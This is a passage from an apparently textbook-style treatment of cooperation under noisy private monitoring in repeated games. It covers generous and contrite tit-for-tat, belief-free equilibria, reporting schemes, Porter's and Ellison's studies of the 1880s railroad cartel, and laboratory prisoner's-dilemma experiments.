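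Willingness to pay is a greater problem in large groups. Two agents can respond to a refusal to pay by ending cooperation, but a group of thousands would collapse if it did so whenever one member refused. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies groups in which each member has a small chance of being a type that never contributes or pays. If payments are voluntary, such a member does better than average because it benefits from what others provide and gives nothing in return. One more member of this type makes almost no difference to a large group, so ordinary members copy it, and cooperation fails however well they can monitor one another. Cooperation can survive if the group can impose involuntary fines that leave non-contributors worse off than everyone else.

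A deposit can make fines involuntary. If each agent left 15 with the service before starting, the service could deduct fines without asking. The agents would then depend on an outside enforcer, which trigger strategies were meant to make unnecessary, and the service would have to report the alarms honestly.

An agent facing a fine also has a reason to deny that the alarm against it was accurate, or that there was an alarm at all. The fines work here because both agents see the same alarms and agreed on the error rates beforehand. If each kept its own log, A could report an alarm against B whenever it wanted to collect the fine of 2.5.

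## When each party sees different evidence

Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own log of what its partner seems to have done. An agent may therefore punish because of an error in its log that its partner knows nothing about. The partner sees the punishment as unprovoked cheating and may retaliate.

### One misreading between two copycats

After each period, each agent gets a private reading of whether the other complied. The reading is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. Both agents play tit-for-tat, so each complies in the first period and then copies the last action it saw the other take.

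If A misreads B's compliance as cheating, A cheats in the next period. B sees this and cheats one period later, while A, having seen B comply, complies again. The agents then take turns cheating until one of them makes another error, and each alternately earns 3 and −1, an average of 1. If the agent that was just cheated fails to notice, both comply again. If the agent that just cheated misreads its partner's compliance as cheating, both cheat until the next misreading.

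Each of these patterns lasts about ten periods on average. In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their time complying together, a quarter cheating together and half alternating. Each agent complies half the time and earns an average payoff of 1 instead of 2.

The error rate does not change these shares. If B complies with probability p, A complies in the next period with probability 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), and p settles at one half, as it does for any other error rate strictly between 0 and 1. Rarer errors only make each pattern last longer, about 500 periods if each agent misreads one action in a thousand. Agents that discount the future therefore suffer less from rare errors than the long-run average suggests. At δ = 0.95, starting from compliance, tit-for-tat is worth 1.34 with an error rate of 5 per cent and 1.96 with an error rate of one in a thousand.

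Tit-for-tat also fails as an equilibrium. With 5 per cent errors, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner would average 1.86 if it ignored its log and always complied, compared with 1.34 if it copied what it saw, so it does better not to retaliate. But if both agents ignored their logs, either could cheat without being punished.

### How much to forgive

An agent playing a generous version of tit-for-tat forgives a share f of the cheating it sees and punishes the rest. It decides whether to forgive by a private random draw each time. Its partner does not need to see the result, whereas the earlier punishments depended on a shared draw.

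The payoffs make the calculation easy. Throttling always costs an agent 1 and always gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. After B complies, A punishes only if it misreads B and does not forgive, which has probability 0.05(1 − f). After B cheats, A punishes with probability 0.95(1 − f). Cheating therefore raises the chance of punishment by 0.9(1 − f), and the punishment costs B 3 one period later. Cheating does not pay if

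0.95 × 3 × 0.9(1 − f) ≥ 1.

The left side is 2.565(1 − f), so the agents can forgive at most 61 per cent of perceived cheats.

To find how often they comply at that level, let c be the long-run share of periods in which each agent throttles. An agent gets a reading of cheating with probability 0.05c + 0.95(1 − c) and acts on 39 per cent of such readings, so c = 1 − 0.39(0.95 − 0.9c), which gives c = 0.97.

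| Share of perceived cheats forgiven | Long-run compliance | Long-run payoff per period | Expected loss from one cheat, which gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 76% | 1.53 | 2.31 |
| One third | 92% | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| 61% | 97% | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 99% if nobody exploits it | 1.98 | 0.51, so cheating pays |

If both agents start by complying, their discounted average payoff at 61 per cent is V = 1.944. The earlier formula for a shared alarm, V = R − g / (ℓ − 1), gives the same figure. A reading that shows cheating is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely after cheating as after compliance, so ℓ = 19 and V = 2 − 1/18 = 1.944. In this game, agents with private evidence can do as well as agents that share an alarm of the same quality and always act alike.

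The agents do need more patience than they would with a shared alarm, because the alarm can end all future cooperation, while generous tit-for-tat punishes for only one period at a time. Suppose the private readings were only as accurate as the original alarm, showing cheating 5 per cent of the time when the partner complied and 45 per cent when it cheated. The agents would have to punish 88 per cent of perceived cheats. They would still average 1.875, but only if δ were at least 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the shared alarm.

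### Generosity, contrition and the tournaments

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and that some unconditional generosity repairs this. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked the first claim by simulating matches of 500 turns. Two tit-for-tat players scored about as well as a tit-for-tat player did against one that chose at random.

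Molander added that a party can be generous without exposing itself to exploitation. In the throttling game, this is true only in the sense that B gains nothing by exploiting A. If A forgives 61 per cent of perceived cheats and B cheats in every period, B averages 1.944, the same as it would earn by complying, while A averages about −0.65.

In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let many strategies compete under random error, with the successful ones becoming more common. Patrick Grim (1996) reports in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that the final winner was a more generous version of tit-for-tat. According to *Forgiveness Math*, an account of this research in Discover magazine, generous cooperators could not establish themselves without harsher strategies, which later disappeared.

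In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes a noisy prisoner's dilemma he ran at a conference in 1988. The players were a Soviet specialist in nuclear strategy and an American professor who had served on the White House staff. Each choice had a one-in-six chance of being reversed, and only the player who made it would know. The American opened with a deliberate defection and defected in six of nine moves. The Soviet player attributed most of these defections to accident, as she had expected, and she scored 25 points to his 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had copied each other's moves but not retaliated after their own accidents, they would have scored 27 and 22.

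That second rule is contrite tit-for-tat. A player that defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation and cooperates, so the retaliation stops. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared it with a generous rule that forgave 10 per cent of defections. They also tested Pavlov, which repeats its last choice after a high payoff and switches after a low one. They entered each new rule against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament, in games averaging 151 moves, with a 1 per cent chance that any choice would be reversed.

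The generous rule outscored all 63 original entries, and the contrite rule outscored all but five. Pavlov ranked below 55 of them. The order changed when Wu and Axelrod ran an ecological simulation, in which each rule's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. After 2,000 generations, contrite tit-for-tat made up 97 per cent of the population. Pavlov had fallen below one in a million by the hundredth generation. Wu and Axelrod explain that generosity can correct either player's error, but contrition can correct only one's own. Once the surviving rules all correct their own errors, that is all each player needs to do, and contrition does it without leaving the player open to exploitation.

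Pavlov did poorly partly because of the tournament's payoffs. A player there could gain by always defecting against Pavlov, because Pavlov keeps returning to cooperation after mutual defection. With the throttling payoffs and rare errors, always defecting against Pavlov helps only if δ is below one half.

Contrition would not help the throttling agents either. In the tournament, players made errors in carrying out their choices and knew when they had done so. An agent that misreads its log does not know it has made a mistake. A retaliates because it believes B cheated, B retaliates in turn because it knows it complied, and the alternation continues as before. Generosity still works because neither agent needs to know who made the error.

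### Why a party may ignore what it saw

A harsher rule does not solve the problem. Suppose each agent plays grim trigger on its own readings and A sees cheating in the first period. If A believes that B is following the rule, it concludes that the reading was wrong. There is a 95 per cent chance that B read A's action correctly and is still cooperating. A can expect an average payoff of about 0.15 if it starts the punishment and about 0.70 if it ignores the reading. A will therefore ignore the reading, so B can cheat in the first period without being punished.

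When the alarm was shared, the agents also knew it was false, but each expected the other to start punishing, so its best response was to punish too. Here A's reading gives it no reason to expect B to behave differently. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, cites work by Hitoshi Matsushima in 1991 and Olivier Compte in 2002 that used this difficulty to prove that cooperation breaks down. Those proofs cover only certain kinds of strategy, so they don't rule out cooperation under others.

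In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi found a way for two players, A and B, to come close to full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when their private readings are almost perfect. Each player starts by choosing at random between grim trigger and, with a small probability, permanent cheating, so a bad first reading may be genuine. If one reading in a thousand is wrong and each player starts as a permanent cheat 3 per cent of the time, a reading of cheating in the first period is correct about 97 per cent of the time. After a long run of good readings, a bad one is ambiguous, because it is about equally likely that A has just misread B and that B is punishing A after misreading A one period earlier.

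The more patient A is, the less willing it is to punish after a bad reading, which undermines the scheme. At δ = 0.95, future cooperation is worth so much that an agent would comply even if it thought there was only a 3 per cent chance that its partner still would, so almost no bad reading would make it stop. Sekiguchi's remedy is to divide the periods among several games. The throttling agents could run 21 games side by side, treating periods 1, 22, 43 and so on as one game, periods 2, 23, 44 and so on as another. The next round of the same game is then 21 periods away, so the effective discount factor is 0.95²¹, or about 0.34. An agent with that discount factor complies only if it is about 97 per cent sure that its partner will too, so any bad reading is enough to make it punish. If misreadings are very rare, the agents average about 1.9.

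### Making the partner's evidence irrelevant

Sekiguchi's players have to work out what their partner probably saw and whether that partner is already punishing them. This becomes very complicated over many periods, because A has to consider what B thinks A saw, and so on. In 2002, Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, published strategies that avoid this calculation. The strategies leave each player indifferent between complying and cheating whatever the other has seen, so neither needs to guess what the other saw. Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski named these belief-free equilibria in 2005.

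Generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of exactly 61 per cent is an example. Whether A is complying or retaliating, B gains 1 from cheating and loses 1 in expected punishment. B is therefore willing to follow any rule, including generous tit-for-tat, and so is A. If A forgave less often, B would do strictly better by always complying. B would then have no reason to punish A, so the harsher rule is not an equilibrium even though it deters cheating.

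One forgiveness rate is enough here because throttling lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whether or not its partner also throttles. In most prisoner's dilemmas the loss depends on the partner's action, so a player needs a separate probability of complying for each combination of its own last action and its last reading.

These strategies depend on indifference, which also makes them fragile. B's payoffs give it no reason to prefer punishing A 39 per cent of the time to never punishing or always cheating. If throttling reduced B's payoff by 1.01 instead of 1 and A did not know it, B would cheat in every period. The same would happen if B's discount factor were 0.90, because the most that A could then forgive is 59 per cent. An agent that forgives less than the calculated limit gives its partner a definite reason to comply, but it must then be willing to punish even when ignoring the cheating would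 give it a higher payoff. Someone designing both agents could program them to do this, but theorists cannot assume it because they are asking what parties will choose for themselves.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski also showed how to calculate which payoffs belief-free strategies can reach. In many games, these payoffs fall short of what patient parties can achieve with shared signals. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, noted that most results without communication assumed almost perfect monitoring. Matsushima was an exception, allowing much noisier signals in the prisoner's dilemma by combining indifference with long reviews like Radner's.

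Takuo Sugaya proved the most general result, which he published in 2022 after circulating drafts for a decade. If the parties are patient enough and their signals are varied enough to tell actions apart, they can sustain essentially any payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. According to Sugaya (2012), they need neither messages nor a shared random draw. Sugaya first builds an equilibrium in which the parties can talk freely, then replaces the talk with coded sequences of actions. For example, an agent might tell its partner what it had seen by cheating and complying in a prearranged order.

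The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in principle, but it does not provide a rule that two agents with δ = 0.95 could run. Its construction requires the parties to be sufficiently patient, play through long blocks of periods, know the probabilities of every signal, and read each other's coded messages through the same noise that caused the problem.

### Private evidence that everyone can infer

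In some settings the parties can work out from their own evidence what the others must have seen. Kosenok studies a duopoly in which each firm sees its own price, and the two prices differ by random amounts that never exceed a fixed limit. If a firm sees a price lower than any that could occur when both comply, it knows that its rival cheated. The rival does not know that it has been caught, so the firms cannot start a punishment together. The firm that detected the cheating therefore produces a high output in the next period, which the rival is certain to notice, and both then compete permanently. If the limit on the noise is low enough, the firms can earn the full monopoly profit with a δ of 9/17 or more, the same threshold as when they see each other's output. When the noise has no such limit, as with the normally distributed shock in the earlier duopoly, a firm can never be certain that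 its rival cheated.

Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, consider firms that sell identical products and see only their own prices and sales. Buyers go to the cheapest firm first, so a firm that undercuts takes sales from all its rivals. When all firms charge the same price, their sales rise and fall together with demand. Each firm therefore has its own trigger level, and every firm can tell from its own sales whether at least one firm's sales have fallen below that firm's level. This gives the firms a shared signal even though none of them publishes anything.

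If demand varies little, only undercutting sets off this alarm, and the firms never punish by mistake. If it varies a lot, weak demand also sets it off, and the firms have price wars like those in Green and Porter's model. Undercutting by the smallest firm is the hardest to detect, because it takes the fewest sales from the others. The argument requires that cheating by one firm harm all the others. If products differed by location, a price cut might affect only the nearest rivals, and more distant firms would not know to punish it.

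A shared alarm that the parties sometimes mishear is an intermediate case. George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed in 2002 that cooperation can survive if the parties nearly always receive the same signal. Rules that depend only on the last few signals are the safest, because the effect of a mismatch soon disappears. Under permanent punishment, one missed alarm would leave one party punishing while the other still cooperates, as private draws would.

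### Reports that do not pay the reporter

The agents could also tell each other what their logs show. With 5 per cent errors, a fine of 1.11 for each report of cheating would deter cheating, since cheating raises the chance of a report by 90 percentage points. But if A receives the fines B pays, A can report B in every period to collect them. B can do the same to A, and the reports then carry no information.

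One solution is for B to pay the fine to an outsider. A then has no reason to lie, but each agent loses 5 per cent of 1.11 per period to false reports, and the average falls to 1.944, no better than under generous tit-for-tat. Three agents can avoid this loss by keeping the fines within the group. A's log determines whether B pays C, B's log whether C pays A, and C's log whether A pays B. No agent's report affects its own income, and compliant agents average 2.

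Obara describes this principle as it appears in two 1998 articles, Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*. Both show that patient parties can sustain cooperation by voluntarily reporting what they observed. Kandori and Matsushima apply this to secret price cutting of the kind Stigler described, and see their result as supporting the conventional view that communication helps firms collude.

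The scheme leaves A indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If A competes with B elsewhere, even a small benefit from harming B is enough to make A report falsely. A and C could also agree that A will accuse B in every period and that C will share the proceeds. The equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only ensures that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

Delay can reduce the cost when there are only two agents. Suppose each reports at the end of every two periods, and B pays an outsider about 23 if A's log shows cheating in both. Compliant agents pay once in 400 reports, and their average rises from 1.944 to about 1.97. The private logs that caused the original difficulty now help, because B cannot see A's log and adjust its behaviour halfway through. In the earlier example of delayed reports, the service had to hide its alarms to prevent such adjustments. Compte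 shows that two parties can almost always come close to an efficient outcome by delaying their reports.

This works only if B can learn nothing from its own evidence about what A has seen. Suppose a network fault that disrupts A's readings also leaves traces in B's log. If B's log is clean after the first period, B knows that A almost certainly read that period correctly. B can then cheat in the second period, because one bad reading does not trigger the fine. Obara points out that longer blocks make this problem worse, so even slight correlation between the parties' evidence can defeat the method.

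Obara uses the correlation to check the reports instead. Suppose A and C both watch B, and when network faults cause A to misread B, C misreads it too 60 per cent of the time. Each incurs a small penalty if their reports disagree. If A sees cheating, there is a 60 per cent chance that C saw it too, so an honest report is more likely to match. If A sees compliance, C saw the same about 98 per cent of the time. A now has a positive reason to be honest. If the errors were independent, A would expect B to be complying, treat a reading of cheating as a mistake that C had probably not made, and do better to report compliance. Obara's own scheme also works for two parties, testing each one's report against the other's. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) develops a similar idea, in which players monitor each other using cross-checked messages as well as their own signals.

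None of this is necessary if reports are hard to falsify. Mouraviev (2006), in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, models firms that can exchange proof of their past output, so that the only decision is whether to meet. Meeting removes the doubt about why a price fell, but it may lead the competition authorities to find the records and fine the firms. Mouraviev finds that meeting is best for firms with intermediate patience. Very patient firms can deter cheating without meeting, and impatient firms are mainly tempted to cheat openly, which meeting does not prevent. He cites the European choline chloride cartel, whose members met every six months to compare sales and verified the figures through a trade association.

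The throttling agents could get evidence of this kind from the service. If it gave each agent a signed count of that agent's own requests, the agents could exchange the counts and would have to trust only the service, not each other's logs. They could treat a refusal to show a count as cheating.

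## What cartels and laboratory subjects do

Economists have searched the records of real cartels and the choices of paid laboratory subjects for the kinds of punishment rules that theory recommends. A cartel's records show prices and quantities but rarely the rule its members followed, and several rules can produce the same run of low prices.

### What the records would have to show

If a cartel punishes as Green and Porter described, its prices should settle at two levels, and the low prices should come in unbroken spells. Each spell should follow an event that looks like cheating, although nobody has cheated. Cheating must also raise the chance of a price war enough to make cheating unprofitable.

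Low prices can have causes other than punishment. Rotemberg and Saloner argued in 1986 that a cartel may lower its price when demand is high to reduce the temptation to cheat. The agreement may also collapse, and the members may later negotiate a new one.

| Explanation | When prices fall | Why they recover | Did anyone cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned punishment | After an unexpected event that looks like cheating | The rule ends the punishment | No |
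| Lower price to prevent cheating | When demand is high compared with what firms expect later | Demand returns to normal | No |
| Collapse of the agreement | After cheating, a new entrant or a quarrel | The members reach a new agreement | Often |

### A cartel that counted railway cars

Most of the evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast between 1880 and 1886, when cartels were still legal in the United States. It began with three members, the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio, and later had as many as five.

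In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison describes how the railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run the cartel. Fink announced the official rate each week and had people count the cars leaving Chicago, so every member knew how much grain the others were carrying. Nobody could see whether a railroad was secretly offering discounts. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, the price is public and output is hidden.

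The counts were noisy evidence of discounts. A railroad with an unusually large share of a week's traffic might have undercut the others, or its customers might have wanted more grain in Philadelphia that week.

The surviving data cover 328 weeks. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports an official rate ranging from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds and weekly shipments averaging about 25,000 tons. Great Lakes ships carried grain more cheaply than the railroads but could not sail in winter, when the lakes froze.

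### Porter's two prices

Earlier writers had treated the cartel's price wars as failed attempts to collude. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the prices instead reflected switches between collusion and competition. In Ellison's notation, he estimated two equations for each week:

log Q = α₀ − α₁ log P + α₂L + noise

log P = β₀ + β₁ log Q + β₂I + noise

Q is the amount of grain shipped and P is the price. L is 1 when the lakes are open and 0 when they are not. I is 1 when the cartel is cooperating and 0 during a price war. The first equation describes demand and the second describes how the railroads set prices.

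Price and quantity affect each other, so comparing them directly would not show how either affects the other. Porter separated the two effects using the opening of the lakes and the cartel's price wars. Opening the lakes takes customers from the railroads but, by assumption, does not otherwise change how the railroads set prices. A price war changes the price but not how much customers would buy at a given price.

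Porter took I, which marks each week as cooperative or a price war, from newspaper reports of price wars, and also estimated it with a switching regression. The regression treats I as unknown, finds the mixture of cooperative and price-war weeks that best explains the data, and gives each week a probability of belonging to either regime.

When newspaper reports were used to identify price wars, prices were about 46 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars. With the estimated regimes, they were about 72 per cent higher. The average price was about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. Using the estimated regimes instead of the reports raised the share of price variation that the model explained from 32 to 86 per cent, though some of the increase is automatic because the method sorts weeks into regimes partly by their prices.

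Porter estimates that the cartel was in a price war in about 28 per cent of weeks. The share is slightly lower when each week is classified by its more likely regime, as in the counts below from Mariuzzo and Walsh's data.

| Year | Price-war weeks in newspaper reports | Price-war weeks in Porter's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 30 | 19 |
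| 1885 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 82 |

Porter's estimates and the newspaper reports agree about the worst years but not about particular weeks. Mariuzzo and Walsh add a third source, a Senate report of 1893, in which the cartel's rate departed from the recommended railway rate in 77 weeks. That total is much closer to Porter's estimate than to the newspapers'. Lee and Porter (1984) developed a method that uses such reports while allowing for errors in them, and again found price wars in which prices fell significantly.

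A switching regression needs an assumption about the noise, because one pricing rule with shocks that cluster around two values could produce the same data as two pricing rules with ordinary shocks. Porter assumed normally distributed shocks, which rules out the first possibility. The raw prices also support two pricing rules. The weekly rate was between 30 and 40 cents before the first price war, then dropped to 16 cents in a single week, stayed low for a long time and later jumped back. Ellison points out that the cost of carrying grain could not have halved in a week.

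Measuring how close the cartel came to a monopoly requires knowing how strongly customers respond to price. Economists often express a seller's markup, as a fraction of its price, as θ divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. A θ of 1 corresponds to a monopoly, 0 to pricing at cost, and one third to Cournot competition among three equal firms. If prices during price wars just covered costs, Porter's price gap implies a cooperative markup of about 42 per cent. With his elasticity of 0.8, θ is about 0.34, so the railroads would have done little better than Cournot firms even when cooperating.

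### What set off the price wars

Porter had shown that there were two price levels, but not that the low prices were a response to suspicious events. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for that response. He let the chance of cooperation next week depend on whether the cartel was cooperating this week and on signs that might have made its members suspicious. He also allowed for the tendency of unusually high demand to persist from one week to the next.

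The second change raised his estimate of the elasticity from 0.8 to 1.8 and put θ at about 0.85, close to the monopoly value. It also resolved a puzzle in Porter's results, which had an elasticity below 1 even though a cartel facing such demand could earn more by raising its price.

Cooperation among the railroads continued from one week to the next with a probability of about 97 per cent, and a price war with a probability of about 93 per cent. These figures imply that wars began about once in 38 cooperative weeks and lasted 14 or 15 weeks on average. Over the long run the cartel would be at war about 28 per cent of the time, the same as in Porter's estimates. According to Hajivassiliou's *Testing Game Theoretic Models of Price-Fixing Behaviour*, the optimal-cartel theory of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti predicts this kind of switching, in which the next regime depends on the present one.

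The evidence on triggers is weaker. Ellison tested whether a price war was more likely after one railroad had an unusually large or small share of the traffic, or after total demand was unexpectedly high or low. An unusually large share and a surprise in total demand both seemed to make a war more likely, but the effects were only marginally significant. Mariuzzo and Walsh interpret the same results as giving little support to the market-share triggers.

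Ellison's accounts of the demand result also conflict. In his slides for the lecture *Dynamic Competition*, unexpectedly low demand causes price wars, but in the lecture itself he says unexpectedly high demand does. The two would point to different reasoning by the cartel. Secret discounts attract extra grain, so high shipments at the official rate are a sign of cheating. Low total shipments are not, and members who could see one another's traffic had no reason to mistake weak demand for a rival's discount.

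Ellison concludes that the triggers he found were too weak to deter cheating. A rough calculation suggests how strong they had to be. Suppose a secret discount raises a railroad's share of the traffic from a third to 43 per cent for a week. If the discount itself costs little, the railroad's profit that week rises by about 30 per cent. If wartime prices only cover costs, a war costs the railroad about ten weeks of normal profit, after allowing for the chance that a war would have come anyway. Cheating is then profitable unless it raises the chance of a war by at least about 3 percentage points.

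In the lecture Ellison puts the actual increase at "a few percent", so on these round numbers the railroads were near the borderline. The data contain only 8 to 11 price wars, too few to settle the question. Fink may have been too slow to retaliate, or he may have used a better trigger that Ellison did not find. The official prices also omit discounts, so a price war may have begun a week or more before it shows up in the data.

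Ellison also looked for actual cheating. If railroads gave secret discounts, in some weeks they should have carried suspiciously large amounts of grain at the official rate. He found some evidence of such weeks. This does not fit the Green–Porter model, in which nobody ever cheats, but it does fit triggers that were too weak to deter cheating.

Later researchers have assumed that the punishment was strong enough to deter cheating and then searched for a trigger that fits. Ellison regards not doing this as a missed opportunity. The assumption would make better use of the few price wars, but researchers could not then test whether the cartel deterred cheating.

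### Lower prices without punishment

Rotemberg and Saloner's explanation does not depend on noise. Suppose three equal railroads can observe demand and one another's prices, and share a weekly profit of 90, so each earns 30. A railroad that slightly undercuts the others takes all the traffic and gains 60. Each complies if the punishment for undercutting would cost it 80 in later profit. In a busy week the joint profit rises to 150, and the gain from undercutting becomes 100. The punishment would still cost only 80, because later weeks will be normal, so the cartel must lower its price until the joint profit is 120 and the gain from undercutting is 80. The price therefore falls in a busy week, even though nobody has cheated or is being punished.

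The end of winter is the best test for the Chicago railroads. Demand for rail transport is high while the lakes are frozen, and everyone knows it will soon fall. Lobato and Walsh's *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* shows that charging the monopoly price may be unsustainable before the lakes open. It links the railroads' rate cuts to the weeks before the opening, but also to new entrants and unexpected demand.

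Ellison found little evidence that price wars were more common, or markups lower, when demand was high, and reported "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh constructed better data on expected demand from the prices of grain for immediate and future delivery in Chicago and New York. They found that markups did vary with predictable changes in demand, but that periods of instability followed unexpected changes in New York grain prices and were not triggered by unusual market shares.

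Both theories can therefore be partly right about the same cartel, which may have adjusted its price to the season in cooperative weeks and started price wars after surprises. An external shock that hits every railroad could also set off a price war in Green and Porter's model, although it is not evidence that any of the railroads had cheated.

### A planned war or a broken agreement

When a price war follows an unexpected shock, the railroads may have been following a rule they all understood. Or the shock may have led to a quarrel, after which each railroad charged what it liked until they made peace. In both cases the price would drop suddenly, stay low for some weeks and then jump back. Porter's method identifies the low prices but cannot show whether anyone had planned them.

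The timing of the price wars does not settle the question either. Of Porter's 82 price-war weeks, 45 came in 1884 and 1885, after a new competitor, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883. A new member requires a new agreement on market shares, which could cause a breakdown. Porter's earlier work on the number of firms showed that an additional member also makes punishment under noisy monitoring less effective.

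*The JEC Revisited* (2009) describes the railroad cartel's record as a series of breakdowns followed by new agreements, and suggests that the railroads' debts made them less able to sustain collusion. It compares them with a cartel of express companies from the same period, which had no breakdowns and whose members were all creditors. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two cartels, and they differed in more than their debts.

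Documents can help show whether a price war was planned or was a breakdown of the cartel when price data cannot. Minutes that set the length of a price war before it began would be strong evidence of a plan, while letters full of threats and new demands would point to a breakdown. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses the records of the American bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 in this way. She found that many of the factors that matter in repeated-game models, including the discount rate, members' knowledge of one another and their ability to design punishments, affected how well the cartel worked.

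A complete lack of punishment would also be hard to reconcile with the theory. Bernheim and Madsen (2017), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, start from two facts that standard models do not explain: cartel members sometimes cheat deliberately, and the others often leave detected cheating unpunished. If so, a researcher who assumes that detected cheating always leads to a price war will misread the record.

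### Volunteers who have to guess

In a laboratory, the researcher sets the payoffs and the noise and can see every choice. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 80 subjects play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A lone defector earned 60 and their partner 13. After every round the game continued with probability 0.9, which serves as δ, and subjects changed partners between games.

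In the treatment without noise, subjects could work out from their own payoff what their partner had done. In the treatment with noise, each subject's payoff included a random number between −24 and 24, so a subject who cooperated and received 30 might have had a cooperative partner and bad luck, or a defecting partner and good luck. Subjects also learned whether their partner's payoff was above or below a level they had chosen in advance, and earned small rewards for correctly guessing their partner's action.

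The cooperation rate was 68 per cent without noise and 40 per cent with it. In the first round of the first game, 61 per cent cooperated with noise and 57 per cent without, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the last three of the ten games, the rates were 37 per cent with noise and 68 per cent without. Evans and Sesmero conclude that subjects learned to cooperate without noise and that cooperation unravelled with it.

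Not every experiment finds that noisy monitoring reduces cooperation. Evans and Sesmero report that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), who gave each player a private signal of known accuracy, found no significant difference between cooperation with private signals and with perfect monitoring. One important difference is that Evans and Sesmero's subjects at Purdue had to judge the reliability of the evidence themselves. Evans and Sesmero's estimates are also less certain than a sample of 80 people suggests, because they ran only seven sessions.

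### Do they punish enough?

The noise at Purdue was bounded. When both players cooperate, each earns at least 24, so a cooperating player who earns less knows that the other defected. This happens in 73 per cent of the rounds in which the other player defects. As with the bounded price shocks in Kosenok's duopoly, players could have chosen to punish only when they were certain, and so never punished a cooperative partner by mistake.

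Such a rule would also have deterred cheating. Defecting always gains a player 12 and costs its partner 35. If players retaliate for one round after a share ρ of the defections they can prove, a defector expects to lose

0.9 × 35 × 0.73 × ρ,

which is about 23ρ. Retaliating after 52 per cent of proven defections would therefore be enough, and players who did so could cooperate all the time. The subjects were a long way from this.

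Subjects punished often. Evans and Sesmero list how frequently each combination of guess and response occurred and call the figures response rates, but the four figures for each treatment add up to 100 per cent, so each is a share of all rounds. After conversion into response rates, the figures show that in the noise treatment subjects defected after about 85 per cent of the defections they thought they had seen. In the other treatment, the rate was about 86 per cent.

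The larger difference was in how subjects treated partners who appeared to cooperate. They defected against these partners 9 per cent of the time without noise and 36 per cent of the time with it. With noise, players therefore gained much less from being seen to cooperate.

Subjects guessed their partner's action wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. If they mistook cooperation for defection as often as the reverse, a defection raised the chance that the partner perceived one by 68 percentage points. That raised the chance of retaliation by about 34 percentage points, for an expected loss of about 10.6 points, less than the 12 points gained by defecting. Without noise, the same calculation gives an expected loss of about 24 points. These averages combine people who always defect with people who respond to their partners, so they only roughly measure what any one player faced. They suggest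 that deterrence failed under noise even though subjects rarely forgave.

Part of the failure was avoidable. When the evidence was ambiguous, subjects guessed wrong about a third of the time, roughly as expected given the weak hint about the partner's payoff. But they also guessed wrong in about 8 per cent of the rounds in which their own payoff was enough to determine the right answer.

### Giving up on conditional cooperation

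To estimate which strategies people use, researchers draw up a list of rules and find the mixture that best explains the subjects' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. Evans and Sesmero started with 20 rules from a 2012 study by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber and narrowed them to ten. The 2012 study used games with implementation errors, which change an action after a player has chosen it. The method can find only rules on the list, and it assumes that each subject follows one rule in all the games analysed.

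Tit-for-tat accounted for about 54 per cent of play in the last three games without noise, but only 15 per cent with noise, where the most common strategy was always to defect. Subjects who responded to their partners under noise mostly used grim trigger. In the first three games with noise, 22 per cent of play fitted tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, but this strategy had become less common by the end.

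That is the opposite of what the analysis of generous tit-for-tat recommends, but there is a reason for it. Grim trigger pays only if enough partners are willing to cooperate, and noise raises the number needed. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, calculate the smallest share of partners who must be playing grim trigger, with the rest always defecting, for grim trigger to do as well as always defecting. When each player has a private signal with error rate ε and the gain from defecting does not depend on the partner's action, the share is

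l × (1 − δ(1 − ε)²) / (δ(1 − 2ε)),

where l is the cost of cooperating divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. At Purdue, l was 12/23, or about 0.52. The share is about 6 per cent without noise and about 31 per cent if signals are wrong 16 per cent of the time. A subject who thought that only one partner in five would cooperate conditionally should have cooperated in the first treatment and defected in the second.

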